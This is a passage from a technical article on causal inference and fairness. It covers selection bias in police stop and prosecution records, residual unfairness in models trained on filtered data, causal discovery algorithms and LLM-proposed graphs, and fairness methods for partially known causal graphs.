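4. Given the recorded circumstances, race is as good as randomly assigned to encounters.

The average effect of race on the minority civilians whom officers stopped is then

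raw gap among stops + ρ × (rate of force in white stops)

The second term accounts for racial stops, where a white civilian would not have been stopped and so would have faced no force. In the invented city, the effect is −8.4 + 15.0, or 6.6 points.

For stops of both groups together, the method gives only a range. The records don't show how often officers would have used force against the white people they stopped if those people had been Black, because they mix Black always-stops with racial stops. In the invented city, the range is 2.8 to 9.8 points, and the true figure is 5.9.

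ρ can't be estimated from stop records alone, because any value from zero to just under one fits them. In the invented city, the effect on Black people whom officers stopped changes from negative to positive when ρ rises above 37%. For New York, Knox and colleagues took ρ from an earlier study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss. Knox and colleagues calculated from that study that past arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians and 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians. Another study, which compared how often stops turned up evidence, implied a figure of at least 34% for Black civilians. Knox and colleagues consider these estimates conservative, because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination. But the estimates could be too high if the unexplained stops had causes other than race that the studies did not record.

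### The New York figures

The New York data contain about 5 million stops from 2003 to 2013, in which officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The correction raises the estimated share of these incidents that would not have happened if the civilians had been white from about 10% to 39%. Most of the incidents involved low levels of force, such as laying hands on someone. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimated number of discriminatory incidents from about 10,000 to 56,000.

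Most of the increase comes from ρ. Even if officers treated everyone alike after a stop, the method would still count about a third of the force they used as discriminatory, because that force would not have happened if they had not stopped people because of their race. This is a reasonable way to count the harm, but it means the 39% does not measure racial differences in how officers treat people after stopping them.

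Knox and colleagues have corrected the article twice without changing its conclusions. According to the *Erratum* (2020), the effect on how often officers pushed Hispanic civilians against a wall rises from 2.4 to at least 22 per 1,000 stops, not 26 as first printed. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one table comparing Black and white civilians, and that correcting it slightly changes the numbers.

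### Does the bias always hide discrimination?

Knox and colleagues concluded that uncorrected comparisons understate discrimination. Macartan Humphreys's note *bias both ways* shows that this conclusion depends partly on their third assumption. In his example, half of encounters involve diligent officers who stop many people but seldom use force, and the other half involve lazy officers who stop few people but are very violent towards minorities.

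| | Stop white, minority civilians | Use force after stopping white, minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent officers | 50%, 60% | 10%, 20% |
| Lazy officers | 10%, 20% | 10%, 90% |

Lazy officers make half of the racial stops but only a sixth of the always-stops, so force against minorities is more likely in racial stops, which violates the third assumption. The raw gap among stops is 28 points, which overstates both the average effect among all stops (26 points) and the effect of race once a stop has happened (25 points).

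Even here, the effect on the minority civilians whom officers stopped is 30 points, which is larger than the raw gap. The formula for that effect doesn't use the third assumption, so the 39% figure for New York doesn't depend on it either, although it still depends on ρ and the other assumptions.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, point out that the average effect of being Black on the risk of police force can have the opposite sign among stops from the one it has among all encounters. Suppose that in every 100 encounters, officers would stop 20 people only if they were Black, 10 others only if they were white, and nobody else. They use force in 11% of stops of Black people and 10% of stops of white people. Being Black then raises the risk of force per encounter from 1% to 2.2%. But if 90% of encounters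 involve white civilians, most recorded stops are of white people whom officers would not have stopped had they been Black. Being Black would have lowered these people's risk of force from 10% to zero, so the average effect among recorded stops is −6.2 percentage points.

This reversal requires that police stop some people only because they are white, which Knox and colleagues' second assumption rules out. Even without a reversal, their bounds describe recorded stops, not the risk that race creates for everyone the police see.

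### Counting encounters

To calculate the effect per encounter, an analyst needs each group's number of encounters. Knox and colleagues propose using traffic cameras to sample passing cars, then matching number plates to police records. The rate of force per encounter is the rate of force per stop times the share of encounters that lead to a stop. In the invented city this gives 8.0% for Black civilians and 4.4% for white civilians, without an estimate of ρ. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) similarly finds that an analyst needs the total number of encounters with minority drivers to estimate how often officers would stop them.

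Zhao and colleagues need only the ratio of Black to white encounters, because they measure the effect as a ratio of risks:

risk ratio per encounter = (risk ratio per stop) × (Black-to-white ratio among stops) ÷ (Black-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the invented city, this is 0.63 × 2.89 ÷ 1, or about 1.8. The method doesn't require the second or third assumption of Knox and colleagues.

In the New York records, the uncorrected risk ratio is 1.29. Zhao and colleagues got ratios between 13.6 and 32.3 when they used surveys to approximate the racial mix of encounters. These ratios are much less certain than the uncorrected one, because the surveys measured who lived in an area or had contact with the police, not whom officers saw. If officers saw Black residents three times as often as white residents, relative to their numbers, the 13.6 would fall to about 4.5. Zhao and colleagues describe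 the surveys as crude approximations. Data on people's movements may be better. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), a study of New York, argues that such data are important and tests how much its results depend on its assumptions.

Counting encounters also does not correct for selection that happens before them. If commanders send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, race or neighbourhood has already influenced who encounters the police. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of where to patrol could produce racially biased policing even if officers treated everyone they saw alike.

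### Discrimination in the second decision

Gaebler and colleagues are more optimistic about filtered records. In their study of prosecutors, S is arrest, R is the race that the prosecutor perceives, V is the content of the case file, and Y is whether the prosecutor brings charges. They define the second-stage effect as

E[Y(r1) − Y(r0) | S = 1]

The effect of R, the race that prosecutors perceive, is the average change in the charging rate if they perceived the people whom police had arrested as Black instead of white. Arrest isn't an effect of R, but it can still make the two groups differ. For example, if officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, prosecutors will receive weaker cases against them.

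The analyst therefore needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same V, the decisions that a person would receive under each perceived race must be independent of the race that the prosecutor actually perceives. If both groups also have cases at every value of V, the second-stage effect is

Σv [P(y | r1, v, S = 1) − P(y | r0, v, S = 1)] P(v | S = 1)

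This is back-door adjustment carried out only on people whom the police arrested.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the formula on simulated cases in which officers discriminated in arrests and slanted their reports, and prosecutors discriminated too. They generated 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of bias. When the analyst had the same information as the prosecutor (race, criminal history and the officer's report), the estimates were accurate on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The analyst didn't need to know why officers had made the arrests. Without the report, the estimates were too low, and the intervals contained the true effect at most 30% of the time. The error was only about 2 points, on true effects of 20 to 40 points, but the datasets were so large that the intervals were narrow enough to miss the true effect most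 of the time.

They then studied 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white arrestees. After adjustment for the recorded facts of each case, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.2. In a separate analysis by sex, the charging rate was 2.5 percentage points higher for men than for similar women.

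Equal treatment at this stage can pass on earlier inequality. Prosecutors charged both groups at nearly the same rate in 1,637 drug possession cases, yet 62% of the people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things. In the invented city, there are at least four defensible ways to define the effect of being Black on the use of force, and none gives a value equal to the raw gap.

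| Measure | Percentage points | What the analyst needs besides race and force in each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap among stops | −8.4 | nothing |
| Effect once a stop has happened | +4.0 | seriousness of each stop |
| Effect on Black people whom officers stopped | +6.6 | ρ |
| Effect among all stops | +5.9 | ρ, which gives a range of 2.8 to 9.8 |
| Effect among all encounters | +3.6 | number of encounters in each group |

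The effect once a stop has happened corresponds to the second-stage effect. A city considering fewer stops needs one of the measures that count force arising from racial stops, while a police department training officers to handle stops needs the second-stage effect.

The two sides disagree about whether filtered records can reveal the second-stage effect. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues replied to an earlier draft of the paper on prosecutors, proving that when race is as good as random across encounters, subset ignorability holds only if different kinds of encounter balance exactly. If nobody is stopped only for being white, officers must be as likely to use force in stops made only because of race as in stops they would make regardless of race, which Knox and colleagues compare to treating jaywalking and assault alike. If the encounters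 also differ between groups before any stop, the bias from those differences must exactly cancel the bias from selection.

Gaebler and colleagues showed that subset ignorability can hold even if a hidden variable affects both decisions. However, their example works only because one type of person makes up exactly half of those arrested in each group. A small change to one arrest rate would make these shares unequal. This is the same kind of coincidence as an employer's direct and indirect effects cancelling out, and an analyst has no reason to expect it.

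When different people make the two decisions, subset ignorability can hold without a coincidence. An officer's suspicion U may affect the arrest, but if it affects the prosecutor's decision Y only through the file V, conditioning on V blocks the path U → V → Y whatever the arrest rates are. Knox and colleagues agree that subset ignorability holds automatically when no unrecorded factor affects both decisions. They doubt that this describes police violence, where the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force.

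The prosecutor example is more plausible but still imperfect. Prosecutors could watch body-camera footage, and what they saw may have affected their decisions, but the county's data recorded only whether footage existed. The data also lacked forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the sign of their estimate for race, but one as informative as the alleged offence could. In their most extreme scenario, the true effect could exceed 13 points. Their finding of little discrimination is reasonable if the data captured most of what mattered in the files, but the data can't establish that.

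Subset ignorability is hard to defend when the outcome is an officer's use of force. The officer's sense of threat influences both the stop and the use of force, and reports written afterwards may exaggerate the threat to justify what the officer did. Gaebler and colleagues also concede that it is hard to imagine changing the officer's perception of race between the stop and the use of force. An exception is when an officer stops a car after dark and can't see the driver until the car has pulled over. Race then has no effect on the stop, so the collider path disappears.

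The same distinction applies in employment. If a recruiter hires people and a separate panel promotes them using only their personnel files, an analyst with those files can study the panel much as Gaebler and colleagues studied prosecutors. If one manager both hires and promotes, the manager's private impressions affect both who is in the data and who gets promoted.

### Models trained on filtered records

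A model can have this problem even when its developers correct it for fairness. Suppose officers in the invented city stopped the most suspicious-looking people in minor encounters, and a developer trains a model on the stop records to flag suspicious people. To make the model fair, the developer sets a separate threshold for each group so that it flags 20% of the people in each group's minor stops.

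The two groups have the same false-alarm rate among people who were stopped, but not among everyone officers encountered. The model flags 18 of the 90 white people in minor stops, which is 2% of the 900 white people in minor encounters. It flags 90 of the 450 Black people in minor stops, which is 10% of the 900 Black people in minor encounters. A Black person in a minor encounter is therefore five times as likely to be flagged as a white person in one. This disparity arises because officers had set a lower bar for stopping Black people, and the correction carried the effect of that lower bar into the model.

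Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou documented this effect with New York's stop records in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). They adjusted a model to satisfy a fairness criterion among people officers had stopped, then reweighted the records to represent the city's population. The adjusted model was still unfair to the groups that the stops had disadvantaged. Reweighting can also help repair such a model, but it requires information about people officers didn't stop, which the training records lack.

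Filtering can also bias a model in favour of the group that faced discrimination. If a manager hires women only when they interview exceptionally well, the women on the staff will tend to outperform men with the same recorded qualifications. A model trained on staff records that uses sex as an input will then overrate female applicants, most of whom have not passed such a demanding interview. A developer who doesn't know how the manager chose the staff can't tell from the staff records whether the model overrates or underrates women.

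## Can the causal graph be learned from data?

In the neighbourhood example, officials rated defendants in group 1 as high-risk 11 percentage points more often than those in group 0. If neighbourhood was a confounder, group membership caused 5 of those points. Suppose instead that more members of group 1 live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods because landlords turn them away. Neighbourhood is then a mediator, and the total effect of group membership is all 11 points.

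| Percentage points | Neighbourhood is a confounder | Neighbourhood is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5 | 5 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 6 |
| Total effect | 5 | 11 |
| Spurious effect | 6 | 0 |

The direct effect is the same in both columns because officials rate group 1 as high-risk 5 points more often in each type of neighbourhood. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) gives general formulas for this pair of graphs, in which reversing one arrow changes the total effect but not the direct effect. If the gap between the groups varied by neighbourhood, the direct effect could change too. The analyst would weight the gaps by the distribution of neighbourhoods in the whole population if neighbourhood were a confounder, but by the distribution in group 0 if it were a mediator.

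A defendant who asks the *Carson* question can mostly ignore this dispute, but it matters for other definitions of fairness. If officials based their ratings on neighbourhood alone, the ratings would be counterfactually fair in the first case and unfair in the second.

Causal discovery algorithms infer causal graphs from data. Most look for conditional independences in the data and keep the graphs that would produce them. This doesn't work for the neighbourhood example, because neither graph implies any independences.

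### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

N denotes neighbourhood, and in the first graph an arrow N → X stands in for family history. To simulate defendants from this graph, one would put half of them in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, then assign 60% of those defendants and 40% of the others to group 1. For the second graph, X → N, one would assign half of the defendants to each group, then put 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The officials' ratings follow the same table in both cases.

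The two simulations produce identical data. In each, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 16.5% of all defendants belong to group 1, live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and get a high-risk rating. The other combinations match as well, because

P(n) P(x | n) P(y | x, n) = P(x) P(n | x) P(y | x, n)

A third simulation, in which a hidden family history determines both group and neighbourhood, can also reproduce these data. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same table.

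Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) showed that two graphs without hidden variables belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. X → W → Y, X ← W ← Y and X ← W → Y are therefore equivalent. X → W ← Y has the same links but is not equivalent to them, because W is a collider between two unlinked variables.

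A partially directed graph, or CPDAG, represents a class of equivalent graphs in one drawing. It shows a link as an arrow if the link points the same way in every graph in the class, and as a plain line otherwise. The three equivalent graphs above become X – W – Y. In the neighbourhood example, all three variables are linked, so no collider has unlinked causes. The class contains six graphs, one for each ordering of the variables, and its drawing is a triangle of plain lines. Some of the six are absurd, such as those in which an official's rating affects a defendant's group.

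### The PC algorithm, step by step

Data can reveal more of the graph when some pairs of variables have no direct link. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) demonstrates it on a four-variable graph, which can be adapted to a hiring case. Group X and talent T both affect qualifications W, and the employer looks only at qualifications when deciding whom to hire (Y). The true graph is X → W ← T with W → Y, but the algorithm starts with only the data.

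1. It links every pair of variables, which gives six lines.
2. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent. Talent is equally common in both groups, so the line X – T goes.
3. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent given a third, then given two others, and so on. Among people with equal qualifications, neither group nor talent predicts hiring, so X – Y and T – Y go. The lines X – W, T – W and W – Y remain.
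4. It looks for colliders. X and T are both linked to W but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on W. In a chain or a fork they would have been dependent until the algorithm conditioned on W. W must therefore be a collider, which gives X → W ← T.
5. It directs any other line that can point only one way. If Y affected W, then W would also be a collider between X and Y, and conditioning on W would have made them dependent. The arrow must be W → Y.

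The algorithm has recovered the whole graph, which shows that this employer doesn't respond to group membership directly. It could do so only because the data included talent. With only X, W and Y, it would have found only the undirected graph X – W – Y.

A variable of this kind might not be enough to determine the total effect in the neighbourhood example. Suppose a housing lottery moved some families at random. The lottery affects neighbourhood and is independent of group, so neighbourhood is a collider between them, and an arrow must point into neighbourhood from group's side. This rules out N → X, which was only a stand-in, but not a hidden family history that affects both group and neighbourhood, because neighbourhood would be a collider in that graph too. The total effect could still be either 5 or 11 points.

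A variable that influenced people's group, and had no other connection with where they live, would show whether group affects neighbourhood or the two only share a cause. It would be associated with neighbourhood only in the first case. It's hard to think of such a variable for race, because ancestry may also have determined where people live.

### What the algorithms assume

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists four assumptions behind the PC algorithm. Every d-separation in the true graph must produce an independence in the data, and the data must be faithful to the graph. There must also be no hidden common causes, and the result of every independence test must be correct.

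Without faithfulness, PC can draw a false graph. For the employer whose direct and mediated effects cancelled out, it would remove the link between group and hiring in step 2 and wrongly make qualifications a collider in step 4. Some methods instead choose the graph with the fewest links that fits the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that these methods can work under weaker assumptions than faithfulness. But they would choose the same false graph here, because it has two links and the true one has three.

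Averin and colleagues consider the fourth assumption the most fragile in practice. A test that wrongly detects dependence leaves a false line in the graph, while one that misses a real dependence removes a true line, and later steps then build on the error. According to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, a single wrong test can affect the entire graph. Suppose the sample in the hiring case is too small to reveal that group affects qualifications. PC then removes the line X – W, which leaves group connected to nothing. Without that line there is no collider, so the algorithm can't direct the lines between talent, qualifications and hiring. An auditor might read this graph as proof of equal opportunity, although X – W is missing only because the sample was too small.

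Three other algorithms appear often in research on fairness:

- FCI works like PC but allows for hidden common causes, and it marks the end of a line with a circle when it can't tell whether an arrowhead belongs there.
- GES, or greedy equivalence search, starts with no lines and then adds and removes them to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity; like PC, it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.
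- LiNGAM assumes linear relationships, no hidden common causes and random variation that doesn't follow a bell curve, and in return it can direct every arrow.

LiNGAM can distinguish graphs within a Markov equivalence class because it uses prediction errors as well as independences between the recorded variables. If experience affects pay, the errors in predicting pay from experience are independent of experience. The errors in predicting experience from pay will usually still depend on pay, for instance by being more spread out at middling salaries. If both variables are normally distributed, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, so LiNGAM can't determine which variable affects the other.

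Binkytė and colleagues tested causal discovery algorithms on 100,000 records simulated from a graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES all directed four arrows correctly and left three undirected, which more data would not change. LiNGAM got the graph wrong when the random variation followed a bell curve and right when it was uniform.

That success is of limited use in discrimination cases, where the protected attribute and the decision are usually categories. Glymour and colleagues explain that causal direction is generally hard to recover from such data, especially when the variables take only a few values. Binkytė and colleagues did not apply LiNGAM to their real datasets because these contained both categorical and numerical variables.

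### What background knowledge can settle

Most discovery software lets the analyst forbid or require particular arrows. The most common reason is time order, since a later event can't affect an earlier one. In the neighbourhood example, the rating comes last, which reduces the six graphs to two. One such fact can settle the direction of several arrows. In the six-variable simulation, knowing that one particular variable came before another would have settled at least two of the three undirected arrows.

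More detailed records can help with the remaining question. An analyst who knows where each defendant lived at birth and at the time of the rating can treat the two addresses as separate variables. The address at birth can't be an effect of the defendant's own group, so it is a confounder. The later address may be a mediator, and the analyst can estimate how strongly group predicts it among people born in the same kind of neighbourhood. The analyst must still assume that nothing else in family history affects later moves, but this assumption is more specific than the original one, and historians or housing researchers may be able to check it.

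Time order can also reveal a hidden cause. Verma and Pearl point out that if every graph that fits the data has an arrow from a later event to an earlier one, an unrecorded common cause may explain the link between them. For example, if an algorithm draws an arrow from a person's current neighbourhood to their race, the common cause is probably family history.

Time order cannot show the direction of links among characteristics that people have from birth. For the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues put race, sex and age in the first tier, prior offences in the second and recorded reoffending in the third. A variable could affect only others in its own tier or a later one. The PC algorithm found links between race and age and between race and sex but could not direct them, so the researchers calculated effects for each graph that remained possible.

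The total effect of race on recorded reoffending ranged from 5 points, in a graph found by FCI where age and sex were confounders, to 12.5 points, in a graph where both were effects of race. The choice of graph mattered even more for what Binkytė and colleagues call indirect discrimination, here the effect of race through age or sex but not through prior offences. This effect was 9.6 points against non-white defendants if race affected both age and sex, but 6.4 points in their favour if the arrow between race and age was reversed.

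Neither of those graphs is believable, because people's race and age don't affect each other. The two are probably associated because of migration and birth rates, or because the data include only people whom the police arrested. An analyst should treat age as a confounder, as Plečko and Bareinboim do, and has no reason to treat sex as an effect of race. PC and GES exclude the graph with arrows from both age and sex into race, because it would add a collider that they didn't find in the data. Much of the range therefore comes from graphs that a knowledgeable analyst would have rejected at the start, but that a discovery algorithm restricted only by time order will not reject.

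### How the choice of algorithm changes the verdict

Different algorithms can also link different variables. On the COMPAS data, PC and FCI produced a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES did not. An analyst who relied on GES would report a direct effect of exactly zero.

The Adult dataset, a set of American census records used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, has produced similar disagreements. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES on seven of its variables, and none of the three found a direct arrow from sex to income. Under PC and FCI, the effect of sex through age and marital status ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points, depending mainly on whether the arrow ran from sex to age or from age to sex. Again, neither affects the other, and the link probably reflects which men and women were in the sample.

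Zanna and colleagues applied the same three algorithms to the Adult data in 2026, using more variables, including race and occupation.

| Algorithm | Directed paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | from sex, both directly and through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | from sex directly; none from race |
| FCI | from marital status only; those from sex, race and age unresolved |

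Here PC and GES both produced a direct arrow from sex to income, which neither had produced in the study by Binkytė and colleagues. The two analyses used the same dataset and algorithms but different variables and settings. A lawyer could cite this literature to argue either that sex directly affects income or that it does not.

The GES graph has no path from race, but Zanna and colleagues distinguish between an algorithm finding no such path under a given set-up and race having no effect on income. The Adult data don't include inherited wealth, the quality of people's schools or how employers treated them, and an algorithm can't draw a path through unrecorded variables. It may also drop a weak link that a larger sample would have confirmed.

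Replacing an expert's graph with a learned one can change the role of nearly every variable. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi et al., 2026) studied how sex affected the risk of death among 299 heart-failure patients, using both a graph drawn up with a medical expert and one learned by FCI. The FCI graph contained only 7 of the expert graph's 27 links, plus 4 others.

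Under the expert's graph, most of the patients' other characteristics were mediators. Under the FCI graph, all of them became confounders except ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The estimated direct effect of sex changed from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0.

These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39 points and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. The sign could easily have changed by chance. The expert's graph is also an unreliable standard, since it came from one person and contains cycles, which the standard methods don't allow. The change of roles is stronger evidence, because smoking and blood pressure do not determine a patient's sex and so can't be confounders unless the way patients entered the sample linked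 them to sex. With so few patients, the algorithm probably failed to detect real effects of sex.

### Tests on graphs with known answers

Researchers need data whose true graph they know to find out which algorithms are right. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, built such data from the variables in the Adult dataset. Their graph had 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. They added measurement errors and a hidden common cause of education, working hours and capital gains.

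PC and GES missed both direct arrows. This is partly to be expected, because the hidden cause violates an assumption of both algorithms, but real data on income surely have hidden causes too. GES found so many false paths from the protected attributes that its overall measure of bias came fairly close to the true value anyway, so an auditor who checked only that measure would have thought the graph was good.

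Zanna and Sano also tried large language models, which can supply background knowledge missing from the data. Such knowledge rules out, for example, an effect of education on sex. One existing method queries a model about pairs of variables, and another queries it about the effects of one variable at a time. Both produced a false direct arrow from age to income. Zanna and Sano's method combined the model's answers with statistical measures of association. It found both true direct arrows and omitted the false one, but it recovered fewer than half of all the arrows in the graph.

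### Graphs proposed by language models

A mostly correct graph can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, asked a language model to reconstruct a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects patients' scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume. The researchers gave the model the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. They then used 100 simulated patients to estimate the effect of sex under each graph the model proposed.

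They asked in three ways, five times each. In 12 of the 15 runs, the verdict differed from the one under the published graph, where the effect was clearly negative.

| How the researchers asked | Average accuracy of the arrows (1 is perfect) | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of variables at a time | 0.59 | 4 of 5 |
| The effects of one variable at a time | 0.65 | 3 of 5 |
| Several whole graphs, then merged and edited | 0.69 | 5 of 5 |

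The last method drew the most accurate graphs on average but never found the effect of sex. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows from sex, so the estimated effect was zero. In three runs, the model deleted every arrow from sex during editing, when the researchers told it to remove weakly justified arrows. Losing the arrow from sex to brain volume barely changes a measure that counts all 19 arrows equally, but it removes the whole effect that a fairness audit is meant to detect.

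Algorithms that used the data did little better. PC and two others found no path from sex to the test score. GES correctly found a negative effect, but only because the effects along nine separate paths happened to add up to a negative total. The path through brain volume had the wrong sign.

The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from July 2024, and covered one effect in one graph. Current models are far more capable and might well draw the missing arrow. A simple safeguard with any model is for the analyst to require it to justify each missing arrow from a protected attribute, as well as the arrows it includes.

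Better models will not remove a difficulty specific to discrimination, because whether one employer's managers respond to an applicant's race is a fact about those managers. A model can learn how sex affects brain volume from medical literature, since that is a general fact about people. A model given only the names of the variables can draw on general patterns in how employers behave, but using those patterns to include or omit an arrow from race to hiring would assume what a court is trying to find out.

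## Can a verdict be reached without a complete graph?

Analysts rarely know every arrow in a causal graph, and neither discovery algorithms nor language models can reliably supply the missing ones. But a verdict may depend on only a few arrows. In the neighbourhood example, a defendant who asks the *Carson* question needs only the direct effect of group membership, which is 5 points whether neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator. Researchers have developed several ways to audit a decision or train a fair model when part of the graph is unknown. Each requires different knowledge, and nearly all assume that no important variable is hidden.

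### Sorting variables by role

Most disputes about arrows don't matter in the standard fairness model, which only requires classifying each variable as a confounder or a mediator. Hidden common causes of two confounders or of two mediators don't matter either. Disagreement about whether a variable such as neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator can still matter.

Such a dispute often doesn't change the conclusion about the direct effect, because the analyst conditions on the variable in either role. Moving a variable from Z to W changes only the weights on the gaps between the groups. In the neighbourhood example, both gaps are 5 points, so the weights make no difference.

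If the gap differs between neighbourhoods, the direct effect depends on how the gaps are weighted. Suppose the gap is 8 points in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 2 points elsewhere. If neighbourhood is a confounder, the weights are the shares of all defendants living in each type, which are equal, so the direct effect is 5 points. If neighbourhood is a mediator, the weights are group 0's shares, and only 40% of group 0 live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so the direct effect is 4.4 points. Either way, the direct effect lies between the smallest and largest gaps, so its sign is certain if all the gaps have the same sign. With gaps of +8 and −7 points, it would be +0.5 points if neighbourhood is a confounder and −1 point if it is a mediator. The analyst should then report the two gaps separately, since neither depends on the disputed arrow.

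The total effect depends more on the role, because the analyst adjusts for confounders but not for mediators. The analyst can estimate the effect under every possible sorting of the disputed variables into these two roles to see how much it could change. Four variables allow at most 16 sortings, and fewer if some of them affect others, because anything a mediator affects is also an effect of X. In the neighbourhood example the estimates are 5 and 11 points, so the analyst can conclude that belonging to group 1 raises the rate of high-risk ratings by at least 5 points, without settling why the groups live where they do.

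These conclusions assume that neighbourhood and the rating have no hidden common cause. If unemployment, which nobody recorded, affects both where defendants live and how officials rate them, neighbourhood is a collider whichever role it has, and the 5-point gaps are biased under both graphs. The agreement between the two graphs would then be no evidence that the answer is right.

### Using only variables that X cannot affect

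A model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that X does not affect. To build one, a developer needs to know which variables those are but not how they affect each other. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, showed how to find them in a partially directed graph, where plain lines mark links of unknown direction. They sort the other variables into three kinds:

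- definite effects of X, which X affects in every graph in the equivalence class;
- definite non-effects, which X affects in none of them;
- possible effects, which X affects in some graphs but not in others.

A variable is a definite non-effect of X if every path from X to it contains an arrow pointing back towards X. Definite effects can be harder to recognise. Suppose plain lines join X to schooling and to neighbourhood. Schooling and neighbourhood are not linked to each other, but both have arrows into savings. If both affected X, X would be a collider between two unlinked variables, and the algorithm would have detected it. X must therefore affect at least one of them, so savings is a definite effect of X even though schooling and neighbourhood are only possible effects.

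The strict version of the method uses only definite non-effects. The relaxed version also uses possible effects, which improves accuracy but may make the model unfair. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) describes the same choice for interventional fairness.

Zuo and colleagues tested both versions on data from 100 random graphs, each with 10 variables and 20 arrows. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction for a person when X changed.

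| Variables the model used | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.621 | 0.288 |
| All except X | 0.637 | 0.200 |
| Definite non-effects and possible effects | 1.031 | 0.023 |
| True non-effects, with the whole graph known | 1.065 | 0 |
| Definite non-effects only | 1.137 | 0 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from discarding the effects of X, which this method requires even when the whole graph is known. Not knowing the graph adds only 0.072 to the average error. The results varied widely, partly because X affected almost everything in about a tenth of the graphs. The researchers derived each partially directed graph from the true graph instead of learning it from data, so the test did not account for mistakes by discovery algorithms.

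The method discards more information than counterfactual fairness requires. In the law school example, a fair model could use the part of each applicant's test score that group membership does not explain, but this method would drop the whole score. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this, but using that part requires knowing the causal model's equations as well as its graph.

Dropping the variables that sex may affect reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. When Zuo and colleagues predicted the mathematics grades of 395 school pupils, sex affected only study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking in the learned graph. Dropping sex and those four variables raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 grade points. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, found a larger loss on the Adult data, where the strict version correctly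 classified 70.4% of people's incomes, compared with 78.7% for a model with all the variables. About 76% of people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would have been more accurate than the strict version and only slightly less accurate than the model with all the variables.

If we also assume that nothing in the graph affects X, every plain line attached to X becomes an arrow out of it. Zuo and colleagues proved that these arrows determine which of the other variables X affects, so no possible effects remain. They used this assumption for the pupils, since nothing else in the data could have changed a pupil's sex.

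The assumption is less safe for race, because the method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Together, the two assumptions imply that if race and neighbourhood are associated, race must affect neighbourhood, which rules out in advance a hidden family history that shaped both. The method also assumes that no earlier decision filtered the sample. Even a "definite" non-effect is certain only if the learned graph is right. With 395 pupils, an algorithm could easily have missed a weak effect of sex on some other variable, and the supposedly fair model would then have used that variable.

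### Penalising the worst case

A developer can instead keep all the variables and limit the largest effect that X could have under any graph in the class. The class may contain thousands of graphs, but the developer doesn't need to examine each one if there are no hidden common causes. Adjusting for the direct causes of X then gives its total effect, so graphs in which X has the same direct causes give the same effect.

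The developer therefore lists the possible sets of direct causes. Every set includes the variables whose arrows certainly point into X, and it may also include any variable joined to X by a plain line. Ten plain lines could give 1,024 sets. But if no two of the ten variables are linked, at most one of them can be a cause of X, because two would make X a new collider, so only 11 sets remain. The neighbourhood example has two sets. Adjusting for nothing gives 11 points, and adjusting for neighbourhood gives 5.

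*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) applies this idea to clusters of variables. Learning a graph of single variables takes many independence tests, and their errors accumulate. Learning a graph of clusters takes fewer. This graph has an arrow from one cluster to another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second, and it doesn't need to specify the arrows inside a cluster.

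The method makes three assumptions:

1. The graph of single variables has no cycles, and no two features have a hidden common cause.
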